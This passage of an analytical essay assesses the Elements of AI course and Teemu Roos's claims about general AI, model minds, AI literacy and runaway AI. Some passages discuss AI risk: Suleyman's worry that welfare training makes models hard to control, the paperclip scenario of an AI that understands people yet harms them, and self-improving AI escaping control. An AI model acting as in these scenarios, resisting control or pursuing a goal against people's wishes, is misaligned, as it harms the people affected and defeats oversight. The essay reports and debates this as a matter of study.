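This is reasonable for a course on search and machine learning. An engineer can measure how often a car brakes for pedestrians without settling whether it understands what a pedestrian is. But McCarthy's remark is about building AI, and gives no reason to think the question is unimportant for deciding how to treat AI.

### General AI and strong AI

The section also distinguishes narrow AI, which handles one task, from general AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would be a machine able to do any intellectual task. It separately distinguishes strong AI, which would be a mind that is "genuinely intelligent and self-conscious", from weak AI, which behaves intelligently without being such a mind.

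Narrow and general AI differ in how much a machine can do, while strong and weak AI differ in whether there is a mind behind the behaviour. A machine could do every intellectual task a person can without having a mind, which would make it general but weak. In principle, a machine could also have a mind and only one skill, just as an animal may feel pain but be unable to do arithmetic.

People often conflate general AI with strong AI. MinnaLearn's *General and narrow AI*, a page from another course by the partner company of Elements of AI, treats the terms as synonyms and requires self-awareness of both. A British government guide, *Artificial intelligence*, also describes general intelligence as being aware of what it is doing. Under such a definition, a machine's mastery of tasks, however many, could not show that it was general.

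### Is general AI still science fiction?

In the March 2023 notes, the course team writes that all the AI methods in use are narrow and that general AI belongs to science fiction. The team adds that researchers have "all but abandoned" the ideal because more than 50 years of effort brought no progress towards it. The Greek version still contained this passage in June 2024.

The Greek translation may not yet include the late 2023 revision, since the Czech version was among the first to get it, according to *Popular AI basics course expanded with current topics and resources*. The English course still had a section on the philosophy of AI in May 2025, according to Elements of AI's *Course overview*, but the overview lists only section titles, so it doesn't show whether the passage is still in the English version.

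The course's view was close to mainstream opinion when it launched. Around that time, Andrew Moore, then dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, said that researchers had "pretty much stopped trying to mirror human thinking" and were working on engineering instead. He also said that current AI contained "no magic," according to Axios' *AI researchers are halting work on human-like machines*. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2018 that the field had nothing close to human-level intelligence after sixty years, which he blamed on the difficulty of the goal rather than a lack of ambition among researchers.

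Even then, "all but abandoned" was an overstatement. Moore was talking about copying human thought, which is only one way to build a machine with general abilities. OpenAI had also published a charter in April 2018 that made AGI the centre of its mission.

The statement about researchers is now wrong. According to MinnaLearn's own page, OpenAI hopes to achieve general AI before the end of the decade. Some company leaders dislike the term, but that doesn't mean they have given up the goal. Gizmodo's *Will 2026 Be the Year That the AI Industry Stops Crowing* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has "always disliked" it. Many academics do have doubts. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* describes a survey of 475 people, two thirds of them from academia, which was part of a study that ended in spring 2025. Their doubts were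 about one route to general AI, and the survey predates the results of 2026.

It is also hard to maintain that all AI is narrow. Bird argues in *Overview of Artificial Intelligence* that ChatGPT is narrow because its one task is generating text, but text is only the form of the output. Its tasks are whatever people use the text for, just as an employee who works entirely by email can use many different skills.

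In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to the company's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Language models also write software and work as agents, carrying out long tasks by taking one action after another. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours. A chess program or a spam filter does nothing comparable, so it makes little sense to group them with language models as narrow AI.

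The models still fall short of "any intellectual task". No model passed Epoch AI's November 2026 test on its own work. Graded by hand against the standard for staff, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. But two Claude models analysed a data centre as well as a contractor would. Epoch's staff are specialists, and most people would probably fail some of these tasks too, so the results don't show that the models are less general than a typical person.

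Current models are therefore neither narrow nor general by the course's definitions. We would rewrite the passage to describe generality as a matter of degree, much as the opening section does for "AIness".

### Could a model have a mind?

In the March 2023 notes, the course team writes, "Weak AI is what we actually have". That was a common assumption, but AI companies now publicly disagree about it, and their answers affect what they do.

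Conversation alone is unlikely to show whether a machine feels anything. Jones and Bergen found that asking about human experiences was among the least effective ways to identify a machine. They suggest that these experiences may be easy to imitate because training data contains so much text about them. A model could therefore describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any.

Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, meaning that their interests matter for their own sake. In October 2026 it announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards them, Business Standard reported in *Can AI 'feel' pain?* The ban applies only in extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark creative themes and research. Because it is so limited, users lose little if the models turn out to feel nothing.

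Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AI systems are not conscious and do not suffer. If he is right, such a ban would protect nobody. TechSpot reported in December 2026 that he had also called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", because models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control.

Even people who think that models might suffer should answer Suleyman's point about control. But his point isn't evidence that models don't suffer, because a belief can be true even if it is dangerous to teach.

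## Does telling people that AI is not magic help them judge it?

"AI is not magic" summarizes what Teemu Roos tells the public, but it is not a quotation. He came close to saying it in May 2021, when he called AI "an everyday thing that does not need to be mystified", according to The Nomad Today's *245,000 people across the EU enrolled in Finland's AI course*. He also described Elements of AI as a kind of "science-based vaccination" against hype and misleading headlines. His profile page at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, *Teemu Roos*, lists a contribution called "Make AI boring again".

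If the course works like a vaccination, people who take it should be harder to fool about AI afterwards. That depends partly on whether the sober account it teaches is correct, and Roos's account has a mixed record.

### What Roos has said since 2018

The University of Helsinki's *Artificial intelligence needs people* is undated, but it must come from the second half of May 2018, because it gives 14 May as the day the course began and treats the EU's new data protection rules, due later that month, as still to come. In it, Roos says that AI applications are not smart yet and that people have exaggerated the pace of development. A program that beats a person at chess is only good at chess, and IBM's much-advertised Watson is a collection of separate methods, each with its own job.

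That was a good description of the AI of 2018. The remark about pace has aged badly, because in 2026 OpenAI's models proved a conjecture that had been open since 1991. Roos was more optimistic about self-driving cars. In the same article, he expected them to be routine in Helsinki by 2028.

Roos's strongest point is his warning that hiring software trained on past decisions will screen out the kinds of people recruiters used to reject. Deleting names, genders and nationalities may not help, because the software can infer them from vocabulary and other small hints. Someone who knows only that the software learned from past decisions can predict this fault. If demystifying AI improves people's judgement, it probably does so in cases like this.

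Typpö (2019), in *5 + 1 Myths about Artificial Intelligence*, put six common beliefs about AI in business to Roos. Despite the title, he agreed with two: that people, not technology, are the main obstacle to wider use, and, more cautiously, that AI creates more jobs than it destroys. He rejected the idea that understanding AI takes a gift for mathematics, and pointed out that people over 80 had completed the course. He worried more about political manipulation and screen addiction than about killer robots. He also thought the true benefit of AI was to make the impossible possible, which is odd given that he wants AI to be boring. His examples were Amazon's recommendations and Uber's matching of drivers and passengers.

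Roos also told Typpö that Europe's inability to keep up with China and the United States was a "purposefully built myth", and that European research was at least as good as theirs. By June 2026 he was saying that European companies were not in a strong position and that this left Europe more dependent on foreign AI. Research quality and commercial strength are different, but a manager who read the 2019 interview would have come away too optimistic.

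Roos said in FCAI's *Artificial intelligence facilitates and increases efficiency, but does not replace humans* (August 2020) that automating intelligence does not mean replacing human intellect, and that AI solutions aim to make human work easier and more effective. This describes many products well, but it was an incomplete account of the whole field's aims even then, because OpenAI's 2018 charter defined its goal as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

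His later statements are partly about tone. In FCAI's *Sci-fi imagery linked to artificial intelligence tells the wrong story*, from April 2022, he says he warns journalists not to use Terminator pictures if they want another interview. In May 2023, when chatbots were widely used, he said in an announcement of the course's first million sign-ups that people needed to "both understand the potential of AI and learn to approach it critically". This seems a better message than the vaccination, which protects people only against believing too much.

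### A plan to run Finland's public services on AI

Roos's approach worked well in a dispute in June 2026. Juha Majanen, the top civil servant at Finland's Ministry of Finance, had told the newspaper Helsingin Sanomat that the public sector, including health and social services, should run on AI by 2031. The ministry expected productivity to rise by at least 20 percent.

Roos called this an eyebrow-raising claim and wondered what calculation could support it, according to a news agency report in Demokraatti, *Tutkija kansliapäällikön tekoäly-hallintohaaveista* (2026). He said studies typically find that adopting AI raises productivity by only a few percent. Most of them cover private companies, but he saw no reason why the public sector should be very different.

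Jarkko Levasma, who leads the ministry's AI project, then told Helsingin Sanomat that there was no actual calculation and that the figure came from the best possible scenario. His admission weakens the claim more than the studies do. A best case is an upper limit, so it cannot support "at least 20 percent". The studies are weaker evidence about 2031 because they measured the tools of their time, and the ministry's forecast was about later ones. The ministry planned to publish three scenarios in the autumn. Anna-Kaisa Ikonen, the minister for local government, still considered the target realistic.

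Majanen also wanted a shared platform where a Finnish cloud service would always host the best AI on the market. Roos answered that this wasn't currently possible, because the leading American companies treat their models as trade secrets and won't place them where Finns could inspect them. Microsoft has offered OpenAI's models with a promise to keep the data in Europe, but Roos doubted that an American company's promise would be enough in every situation. Majanen replied that the models could be European, Nordic or even Finnish. That would address the worry about control, but if Roos is right about European companies, the platform would no longer have the best AI on the market. Roos suggested that some services could use smaller, openly available models, which an agency can run on its own computers.

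Majanen had said Finland had no alternative to adopting AI as widely and quickly as possible. Roos said there are always alternatives and people should be able to discuss them. In *Tekoälystä ymmärrettävää* (Roos, 2021), a text for the Finnish parliament, he had already called the basics of AI a civic skill, partly because a few technology experts shouldn't set the rules alone. But his most effective question to the ministry was where its number came from, and anyone can learn to ask that without knowing what a neural network is.

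### Why a sense of magic feeds hype

The roboticist Rodney Brooks suggests that people accept large claims about AI so easily because they can't judge the limits of a technology they don't understand. In an essay on mistaken predictions, Brooks (2017) imagines handing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton sees it play a film, produce church music and display his own annotated *Principia*, then learns that it can take photographs, do arithmetic and light up a dark room. Because he has no idea how it does any of this, he might wonder whether it can turn lead into gold, or assume that it works forever because he doesn't know about batteries.

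Brooks concludes that once a technology seems like magic, nobody can refute a claim about it. He says that when he doubts in debates that general AI would be dangerous, people regularly tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be. He replies that this is not an argument, because nobody knows how to build such a system or what properties it would have.

This argument is a good reply to someone who claims unlimited power for AI, but it doesn't support a confident low estimate of what AI can do. Newton could just as easily have failed to guess that the phone can connect him to someone on another continent. In 2017, Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class. He used this to argue that AI was a long way from writing better AI. Language models now write software and do some AI research. But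 Brooks also expected people to underestimate AI in the long run, and admitted that he might be too conservative about how fast it would progress.

### Do people who know more about AI judge it better?

The most relevant evidence comes from Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*. Most people they polled expected those who know more about AI to want to use it more. Their seven studies generally found that people who know less about AI want to use it more.

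One study compared 27 countries and found that those with more AI expertise were less open to AI products, with a correlation of about −0.6. The expertise score counts things like AI job titles and online coursework, so it is a poor measure of what ordinary citizens know. The link also weakened by 40 percent after the researchers adjusted for human development.

The other six studies asked individuals 17 or 25 multiple-choice questions about AI. The table shows how much willingness to use AI changed with each extra correct answer. The correlations are calculated from the reported t statistics.

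| Participants | Measure of willingness | Change per correct answer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 234 undergraduates | Using a chatbot for written assignments (1–5) | −0.05 | −0.23 |
| 401 online workers | Past use of five kinds of AI tool (1–5) | −0.09 | −0.28 |
| 1,006 people representative of the US | Preferring AI to a person for 5 tasks (1–7) | −0.10 | −0.32 |
| 1,000 online participants | General openness to AI products (1–7) | −0.04 | −0.07 |
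| 1,099 online workers | Preferring AI to a person for 26 tasks (1–7) | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| 1,006 consumer panel members, group 1 | Preferring AI for 10 tasks that seem to need human qualities (1–7) | −0.12 | – |
| The same panel, group 2 | Preferring AI for 10 tasks that don't (1–7) | +0.08 | – |

The effects are mostly small. In the representative US sample, someone with ten more correct answers out of 25 would score about one point lower on the seven-point scale. In the study of general openness, ten more correct answers would change the score by 0.4 points.

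Tully and colleagues think that a sense of magic explains the link between knowledge and willingness. They asked people how far they agreed with statements such as "Artificial intelligence seems like wizardry", and people who knew less about AI agreed more. But in the representative sample, the sense of magic accounted for only about a tenth to a third of the link. In the study of general openness, the path through magic and then awe was about as large as the whole link, but the link itself was tiny.

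In the same study, people who knew less about AI found it more magical, but they also rated it as less capable of tasks such as composing a song or driving a car, and they feared it more. So learning about AI may raise people's estimate of what it can do, which complicates Brooks's account. Both could be right, because Brooks was writing about imagined future machines and the study's questions were about existing tasks.

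The consumer panel gives the best hint that knowledge helps people discriminate between uses of AI. Those who knew more about AI were less keen on using it to write an opinionated editorial, and keener on using it to check facts and sources. But the researchers sorted the tasks by whether they seemed to need human qualities and didn't measure how well AI did them, so we can't tell whether the more knowledgeable people's preferences were more accurate.

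A reanalysis, *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), also weakens the result for past use. It finds mainly that people who scored lower on the test were more likely to have tried several less common tools. For text tools such as ChatGPT, where the data are best, the link was small and not significant after adjusting for demographics, but significant with the original study's controls.

More importantly for a course, Tully and colleagues measured what people already knew and didn't teach them anything. They warn that demystifying AI may reduce its appeal, but leave it to later research to test whether education has that effect. Less appeal would be a problem for a company selling AI, though a teacher might not mind if students only dropped uses that were worth giving up.

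There seems to be no well-known study of whether Elements of AI changes what its learners believe. Most published figures cover participation. The Nomad Today reported that by May 2021, 244,902 people across the EU had enrolled and 15.9 percent of them, about 39,000, had completed the course. The goal was to train one percent of EU citizens, or more than four million people. In the same article, the University of Helsinki's rector said that about 2 percent of Finns had completed the course. She may have meant sign-ups, because 2 percent is about 110,000 people and Roos put Finnish sign-ups at about 120,000 that October.

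A low completion rate means that sign-ups are a poor measure of how many people the course has taught. The course may still be succeeding, since someone can read the first chapter, learn what they wanted and leave.

The usual course surveys give little evidence of whether students have become better at judging AI. In an evaluation of a different course, *The Essentials of AI for Life and Society* (2025), University of Texas students rated their skills at the end of the course, both as they were then and as they remembered them from before. The average rating rose on all ten questions. But students who have just spent a term on a subject will usually feel they know more about it, whether or not they have become better at predicting when a chatbot will be wrong.

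### "Just maths"

People often expand the slogan to "AI isn't magic, it's just maths." In a personal blog post, *It isn't magic*, Wheatley (2025) objects that this proves nothing, because something can be explained without magic and still be powerful. For example, turning lead into gold is nucleosynthesis rather than alchemy, and putting a dead person's heart into a living one is transplant surgery rather than necromancy.

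Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, make this objection in *Aren't AIs "just math"?* on the book's website. Calling an AI just maths, they write, is like calling a human just biochemistry or a tiger just a set of chemical reactions. A thing's parts needn't resemble what it does, just as ones and zeros can encode a picture of flowers. They argue that arithmetic already lets machines write poetry and play chess, so anyone who thinks it can't do more should say what the limit is and how they know.

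Yudkowsky and Soares are right that being made of maths sets no useful limit on what AI can do. This removes a bad reason for reassurance, but it doesn't show that AI will become dangerous, just as tigers being made of chemicals doesn't show that house cats are dangerous. They also agree with Roos that AI is not magic, so telling people this doesn't help them choose between the two views.

In Aalto University's *Mihin tekoäly ja sen supervoimat pystyvät?*, a Finnish podcast transcript posted in April 2023, Roos tells a story that helps show when an explanation does reveal limits. About 15 years earlier, several research groups tried to build a text search for video, using episodes of *Buffy the Vampire Slayer*. The other groups could find dark or red parts of the picture, while the Helsinki group could find sword fights. It had found plot summaries online, matched the lines they quoted to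 the time-stamped subtitles, and estimated the timing of everything in between. The other groups called this cheating, but Roos tells his students to do the same.

If you know the trick behind the search, you can tell that it will miss anything the plot summaries left out. You can tell much less about a language model from knowing how it learns, because nobody wrote down the steps it follows to reach an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that even its developers don't fully understand how the simple parts produce the complicated behaviour.

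Roos underestimated this problem in his 2021 text for parliament. He correctly explained that GPT-3, an early language model, produces text by predicting one word after another. He then wrote that such models contain only information about how likely words are to occur together, and blamed this for their gaps in logic. But representing some of the mathematics is a good way to predict the next line of a proof, and nothing in the training procedure prevents a model from doing this. His practical advice was sounder. He warned that GPT-3's claims were often false and hard to check, and doubted that politicians should rely on models like it.

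### Is runaway AI nonsense?

In the podcast, the host asked Roos about warnings from Elon Musk and the physicist Max Tegmark that AI could become too clever to control. Roos called the idea "ihan täyttä höpöhöpöä" (complete nonsense) and suggested that such people are famous because they exaggerate. Even if he is right about their motives, their warnings could still be correct.

The scenario needs AI that improves itself better than people can improve it. Roos thinks this misunderstands science, which is open-ended and has no single score to maximise. The board game Go has fixed rules and a clear definition of winning, so the developers of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go, only needed to optimise. The program couldn't go outside those rules, for example by playing a pink stone. In 2018 Roos had also argued that scientific problems get harder as knowledge accumulates, and concluded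 that AI was unlikely to surpass humanity's collective intelligence.

This argument still has some merit, as the models' lack of originality in Epoch AI's tests suggests. But much of AI research does have scores, such as a model's prediction error or the cost of running it, so it resembles Go more than Roos allowed. OpenAI's agents already complete many of the shorter research tasks that staff give them. AI that helps to improve AI therefore exists, and "complete nonsense" has aged worse than Roos's other claims, although this doesn't show that the process will run out of control.

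Roos's 2018 answer to the paperclip scenario is also weak. In the scenario, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because they compete for raw materials. Roos replied that an AI clever enough to escape control would have to understand people well enough to know that they want more than paperclips. Brooks made nearly the same argument in 2017. But an AI could understand what people want without acting on it, just as a successful swindler understands his victims' wishes and still cheats them.

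*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes a stronger case for calm that doesn't depend on how AI works inside. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They argue that a new ability changes society only after people have turned it into products, found uses for it and reorganised their work around it. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign the buildings and the way people worked in them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends on what people let it control.

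This supports Roos against the Ministry of Finance better than any account of neural networks does. Five years is a short time to reorganise a country's health and social services, however good the models become. The need to reorganise also explains why early productivity gains of a few percent don't show how large the eventual gains will be.

The argument is weakest for AI research itself, because the companies that build the models are also their first users and don't have to wait for a hospital or a ministry to change how it works.
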